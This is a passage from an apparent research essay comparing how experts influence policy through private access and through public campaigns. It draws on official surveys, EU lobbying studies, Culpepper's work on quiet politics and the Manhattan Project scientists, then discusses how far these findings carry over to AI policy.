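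Nelson and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together. They first dropped five activities that few respondents rated highly, including opinion pieces, broadcasting and government jobs. The remaining 11 fell into four groups: research uptake, teaching, media and expert consultation. Answering informal requests for advice was grouped with research uptake rather than paid consulting. Publishing and informal advising therefore seem to be parts of one activity, in which an official reads something and then contacts the person who wrote it.

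The ratings probably overstate the influence of private contact, because a researcher remembers a meeting that led to a new rule but may never learn that a minister read their opinion piece. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The averages also include people who never tried an activity, so someone who has never written for a newspaper can score the same as someone who wrote 20 articles without effect. This probably explains the low score for government jobs, since few academics have held one. That score is a poor measure of how much those few achieved.

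Australian researchers Chapman, Haynes and colleagues gave the media much more credit in *Reaching “an audience that you would never dream of speaking to”* (2012). They interviewed 36 people whose peers had voted them the most influential in six fields of public health, such as tobacco control and injury prevention. Of the 35 who then completed a questionnaire, all but one said they generally answered media requests, and 57 percent said they often approached the media themselves.

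Most interviewees who explained why publicity mattered talked about its effect on the agenda. One thought the public would have been less willing to accept tobacco laws without the "softening up" from earlier news coverage. Others described coverage as a way to create demand that politicians would eventually feel.

Publicity can also lead to private access. In a related study by some of the same researchers, three-quarters of the Australian politicians interviewed placed great importance on an expert's media profile. One political adviser knew no other way to identify an expert. A minister's office may therefore call an academic who appears on the evening news instead of an equally knowledgeable colleague.

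However, many of the 36 had voted for colleagues partly because those colleagues were often in the media, and people chosen partly for their media presence are likely to think the media matter. Chapman and colleagues also had no comparison group of researchers who gave as many interviews but changed nothing.

Campbell, Redman and colleagues (2009), in *Increasing the use of evidence in health policy*, interviewed 38 health officials and 41 researchers in the Australian state of New South Wales, 79 and 82 percent of those who were available. Officials seldom used research to decide which problems to work on. Two-thirds had done so for less than a quarter of their policies in the past year. Only 11 percent had used research that rarely to decide what a policy should contain.

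Researchers saw their role differently, with 49 percent saying their findings had helped get an issue on the agenda. Both groups could be right, because research can draw attention to some problems even if most reach officials in other ways. Officials may also not realise that a news story that prompted a minister to act was based on research.

Officials in New South Wales wanted more private contact with researchers than they had. About three-quarters had wanted to discuss an idea with a researcher in the past year, but only 57 percent of that group could easily reach a suitable one. An expert who is easy to find could probably gain some access without a campaign.

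### Where officials find expertise

Talbot and Talbot (2014), in *Sir Humphrey and the professors*, invited all 4,312 senior British civil servants on a commercial contact list to take part in a survey and received 340 usable answers, or 8 percent. Respondents could tick any of 18 ways in which they came across academic research and expertise:

- Reports: 79 percent
- Newspapers and weekly magazines: 61 percent
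- Professional journals, and academic journals: 55 percent each
- Existing relationships with academics: 50 percent
- Submissions that academics send to government: 46 percent
- Events where academics speak: 44 percent
- Social media: 27 percent

More of these officials found research through the press than through academics they already knew. Talbot and Talbot suspect that officials often first learn of research from a newspaper article and then look for the full report, but they had no direct evidence of this. If they are right, an expert can reach the same official through both the article and the report, and it would be a mistake to credit only one. An expert who gives an interview without a readable report to back it up may waste the attention it attracts.

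The American evidence comes from a survey of former national security officials. In *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) contacted 915 people who had held senior posts under George H.W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush, and 234 of them, about a quarter, completed the survey. Sixty-six percent said classified government reports were very important for doing their jobs, 64 percent said the same of newspapers, and 18 percent of academic books and articles. The question covered information of every kind, so officials presumably used newspapers mostly for news, not research.

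Another part of the survey shows more clearly that scholarship reaches officials through the press. Avey and Desch asked officials how they had learned about the democratic peace thesis, the claim that democracies rarely fight each other. Of the 123 who knew of it and answered, 67 percent had read about it in opinion pieces and 42 percent in scholarly works. The pattern did not hold for every theory, since twice as many officials had read Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations" argument in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* as in the *New York Times*.

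The academics whom Nelson and colleagues surveyed ranked opinion pieces near the bottom of their list, but these officials often learned theories from such pieces. The two groups worked on different subjects, but the contrast would make sense if writers rarely find out who reads their work. Officials who read about a theory also may not act on it. Just under half of those who knew the democratic peace thesis said that it influenced their work.

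When officials in the American survey used arguments from social science, 69 percent said these mainly gave them intellectual background, and only 13 percent said the arguments applied directly to their work. This is the conceptual use that Weiss described. It makes routes of influence hard to compare because officials rarely remember where background knowledge came from. Asked how scholars should contribute, 87 percent of officials chose informal advice and 36 percent chose formal participation in making policy.

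Both surveys left out most of the people they were trying to describe. Talbot and Talbot argue that the variety of answers shows no obvious self-selection, but only 8 percent replied, and the range of their answers can't tell us what the other 92 percent think. Civil servants with no interest in academics had little reason to fill in the form. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* points out that respondents to the American survey were overwhelmingly senior and from the Defense Department, although junior staff often use scholarship. That omission matters a lot for AI policy, because aides and agency specialists draft much of the text.

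Later surveys have not solved the problem. TRIP, a research project on international relations at the College of William & Mary, ran a second survey in 2017 and 2018 that drew 625 replies, according to its *Policymaker Surveys*. According to TRIP's *Policymaker Report 2022*, 291 of 3,579 people (about 8 percent) replied to the next survey, which also covered trade and development.

Universities have put more money into the official channel and researchers have become more interested in it, according to *Government and academia* (2026), an Institute for Government report that draws on more than 30 interviews with British officials, academics and people who work to connect them. The report warns that more activity does not necessarily mean a more effective exchange of knowledge. The number of meetings a university has with officials measures its access, not how effectively knowledge is exchanged.

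### Lobbying campaigns followed to a decision

Political scientists who study lobbying can avoid some of these problems by checking whether a group got what it wanted. In *Lobbying strategies and success*, De Bruycker and Beyers (2018) compared inside (private) with outside (public) lobbying on 78 proposals for European Union legislation. They analysed media coverage of the proposals and interviewed more than 200 people who had worked on them.

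Neither private access nor public campaigning was better overall. Public campaigning, or outside lobbying, succeeded when the lobbyist's position had wide support in media debates and when the lobbyist worked in a coalition with other organised groups. De Bruycker (2016) similarly writes in *David and Goliath in Brussels* that groups with a popular position do substantially better when they engage with the media, while groups with an unpopular one are generally better off working behind the scenes.

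One plausible reason is that coverage shows politicians how many people are on each side. This helps a group that most commentators agree with, but it also reveals when a group has almost no support, and may alert opponents who had not noticed the proposal. Coalitions could help for a similar reason, because officials see broad support, or because several groups have more staff than one.

In a study of 125 EU legislative cases from 2008 to 2010, De Bruycker found that media attention helped lobbyists only if they managed to present their position as serving the public interest. Independent AI researchers may find this easier than companies do, but the researchers' critics can also claim to serve the public interest, for example by arguing that strict rules would delay medical advances.

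De Bruycker and Beyers measured support within media debates, which may differ from support in opinion polls. For example, ControlAI's poll found public support for strict AI rules, but the people quoted in British newspapers may not share that view. To apply the EU result, a campaigner would have to count the published statements for and against the proposal.

These studies measure success, which can overstate the influence of a group whose position is already popular. Even so, the finding suggests that a newspaper campaign is unlikely to make up for a failed meeting when an expert's view has few public supporters.

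### Quiet issues and noisy ones

Public attention also changes who wins policy disputes. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied corporate control, the rules that decide who can take over a company, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Most voters have no opinion on these rules, so they have low salience, meaning the public pays them little attention compared with other issues.

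Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, argues that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted when the issue drew little public attention. They relied on superior lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators much more than on campaign donations. Managers knew more about the subject than anyone in government, and *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the book, adds that reporters also deferred to their expertise. Political parties could have hired their own specialists, but Culpepper (2012), in *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, explains that they had little reason to spend money on a question that neither voters nor the media cared about.

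Culpepper (2012) uses executive pay as a contrasting case because the public does care about it. In the book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he sums up the argument as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

In Culpepper's account, the experts who prevail on quiet issues are managers with a stake in the outcome. An independent AI researcher has some of the same advantage, since officials who don't understand a technical question will often defer to someone who does. But the researcher loses much of it when a company sends its own engineers, who know the systems better. According to *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, a later paper on the same theme, business is influential partly because government needs its expertise to understand complex technical situations. Quiet conditions therefore suit an independent expert best when no company objects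 to the proposal, as with a clearer definition or a better reporting form. If a company objects, the expert has reason to want more public attention on the issue.

Scandals can supply that attention. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, Culpepper includes AI regulation among the cases in which public outrage can disrupt quiet politics. The article reports that he compares scandals to earthquakes. The break-in at Hugging Face and the reaction in Congress fit this description, but the attention weakened the companies' control of the subject without producing a law.

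Even a widely publicized bill can contain clauses that get little public attention. California's SB 53 was well known, but legislators still removed its requirement for independent audits. The public may have cared whether California regulated AI but paid no attention to who would check the companies' reports. The tenfold rise in the EU's compute threshold for general-purpose models drew even less attention. If Culpepper is right, companies should have the most success on details like these, and campaigns about the dangers of AI in general should help least.

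### The Manhattan Project scientists

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs used both private access and public campaigns on closely related questions within about a year. In the spring of 1945, several scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory worried about a surprise attack on Japan and the arms race that might follow. Because of wartime secrecy, they could raise these concerns only in private. In May the physicist Leo Szilard visited James Byrnes, who would soon become secretary of state, and failed to persuade him.

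In June a committee under the physicist James Franck sent the War Department a memorandum urging the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries, in the desert or on a barren island, before using it in war. A panel of senior scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer advised that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman, who probably never saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

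After that the scientists could speak in public. In October 1945 Congress received the May–Johnson bill, a War Department proposal for controlling atomic energy, and the House military affairs committee at first gave it a single day of hearings. Scientists objected to the role it gave the armed forces and to its harsh penalties for breaking secrecy. They formed associations at the project's sites, talked to reporters and civic groups, and sent members to Washington to lobby. These associations joined to form what became the Federation of American Scientists.

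Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, put atomic energy under a commission of five civilians, kept strict secrecy rules, and gave the military a formal liaison committee. The scientists' larger aim, international control of atomic weapons, failed at the United Nations.

These cases don't clearly show that public campaigns work better than private appeals, because the two concerned different decisions. The private appeals were meant to change a wartime government's plans for a weapon within weeks, while the later campaign had ten months to affect a peacetime law. The campaign also worked partly in private, since the physicist Edward Condon advised McMahon's committee and others taught senators basic nuclear physics. McMahon also had ambitions of his own, and some of Truman's staff already disliked the War Department's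 bill.

The history best illustrates how the two routes can work in sequence. Public attention made it harder for Congress to pass the first bill quickly, which gave the scientists time and access to help shape another. The history also fits Culpepper's argument, because the War Department lost control of the bill once it drew wide public attention. Few AI researchers can count on similar conditions. In 1945 the public had just learned what these scientists could build, and for a while they were in great demand in Washington.

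### The routes side by side

The table sets out the strongest evidence for each route, drawn from the cases and studies in this and earlier sections.

| Route | Policy stage | Strongest evidence | Size of effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact with legislators | Drafting | Randomised trial with 96 congressional offices | 23.3 percent more offices introduced a bill with research language, perhaps six to ten offices | Child and family policy, with no organised industry opposed; bills not followed to a vote |
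| Work inside government | Implementation | Records of which tested letters US city departments kept using | 67 percent kept when the trial changed an existing letter, 12 percent when it created a new one | Shows what departments keep, not what an expert on the staff adds |
| Written comments | Drafting of rules | Love's comparison of agencies' citations with changes to 854 federal rules | About a third of citations came with a change to the binding text | The agency may have planned the change already |
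| Appointed panels | Drafting | Wording shared by the California panel's report and SB 53 | Five of eight principles in the findings, and three criteria in the operative text | One case; the legislature dropped the audits |
| Work with developers | Implementation of company policy | Company accounts of flaws that government testers found | Two flaws fixed within one business day; no known delay to a release | The companies wrote the accounts |
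| Public pressure on developers | Adoption of company policy | Dated documents on OpenAI's exit agreements | Main clauses dropped six days after the first article | Staff had their own savings at stake |
| Press coverage and open letters | Agenda | Experiments that randomised when US outlets ran stories | 19.4 percent more discussion on the first day, gone by about the sixth | Measures social media posts, not decisions |

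The figures in the fourth column are not comparable because the rows count different things, such as congressional offices, letters, clauses and social media posts. Six offices that add a reference to research may matter less than one clause in a law that binds every large developer.

The experiments with state legislators come closest to a fair comparison. The technical briefing raised support for a bill by 60 percent in relative terms, while messages from constituents raised it by about 20 and 12 percentage points. If a third of the legislators who had no briefing supported the bill, a 60 percent increase would also be 20 points, and the private and public routes could have had the same effect. But the bills differed, and the messages came from constituents, not experts.

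### Why the evidence does not produce a ranking

Because experts do not choose between private access and public campaigns at random, the less effective route can appear more successful. Suppose they make 100 private requests to officials, 90 small and 10 large, and campaign publicly for another 100, 10 small and 90 large. The results, in invented numbers, might look like this.

| | Small requests won | Large requests won | Total won |
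|---|---|---|---|
| Private contact | 45 of 90 (50 percent) | 1 of 10 (10 percent) | 46 of 100 |
| Public campaign | 6 of 10 (60 percent) | 18 of 90 (20 percent) | 24 of 100 |

Private contact appears nearly twice as effective overall, although the public campaigns did better on both small and large requests. Something similar probably happens in practice, because public campaigns take on cases where private persuasion has already failed. OpenAI's employees objected to the exit agreements privately before anyone went to the press, and Szilard appealed to Byrnes and Truman before he helped to organise a public campaign.

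The bias can also favor public campaigns. If groups tend to go public when their position is popular, as the EU findings suggest they should, then campaigns will include more requests that were easier to win. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI. A researcher could reduce both by sorting requests by size, cost to the company and public support before comparing routes. However, judging a request's size after the outcome is known would introduce hindsight bias.

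Self-reports have a different problem, which is that each side remembers the part it saw. Both may forget a colleague who passed on an idea informally, although in the American survey about half of the officials who knew one of the main theories had heard of it from colleagues. A better survey would ask everyone involved in a single decision, such as setting one reporting deadline, what had affected it, and check their answers against dated drafts.

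A combined experiment could supply the missing comparison group, which is the hardest gap to fill. Researchers have already randomised briefings for legislators and the timing of news stories, and they could randomise both at once. Suppose 200 state legislators in different districts will all consider a bill on reporting AI accidents. Researchers could assign 50 to a private briefing, 50 to stories in their local press, 50 to both and 50 to neither, and record who co-sponsors the bill or votes for it.

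The design compares 100 legislators who had a briefing with 100 who did not, and does the same for press coverage. It would probably detect an effect of 20 percentage points from either, but would often miss an effect of 10. Whether a briefing works better after a news story is the more interesting question, since Talbot and Talbot's guess and the Manhattan Project both suggest that the routes help each other, but testing it would need many more legislators. Some of the effect would also spread between the groups, because legislators read each other's local news, and the results would cover only one bill.

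### How far the findings carry over to AI

The findings about how officials work probably apply best to AI. Officials in London and Washington read newspapers, prefer short documents and ask people they can reach. These habits depend more on workload than on subject, so an aide who covers AI probably behaves much like one who covers health. Some details are certainly out of date, and officials who now ask a language model to summarise research may see fewer newspaper articles than those in the 2011 and 2014 surveys did.

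The ratings from academics carry over less well to AI. The academics Nelson and colleagues surveyed study government, and about a quarter had worked full-time in policy or administration. A machine learning engineer is likely to have fewer contacts in government and less sense of what an official can do. The Australian health researchers also had decades of fairly stable evidence on smoking and skin cancer. Evidence on what AI models can do may be out of date within months, so routes that allow repeated contact have an advantage over a single report or article.

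Which findings from the lobbying studies apply largely depends on the part of AI policy. In Schiff's data for 2017 to 2019, Congress posted fewer than seven tweets about AI in a typical week, but by the autumn of 2026 AI was an election issue. Whether to regulate frontier models now gets a lot of public attention, so the findings about popular positions and coalitions are the most relevant to that question. How to count training compute and what an auditor must examine still get little enough attention for Culpepper's argument to apply.

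AI companies may have an even greater advantage on those quiet questions than the managers he studied. Many outsiders can read a takeover law and work out whom it favours, but only the developer can see how an unreleased model behaves in testing, unless it gives someone else access. An independent AI expert's private influence therefore depends partly on rules about disclosure and outside testing, which experts and companies are also fighting over.
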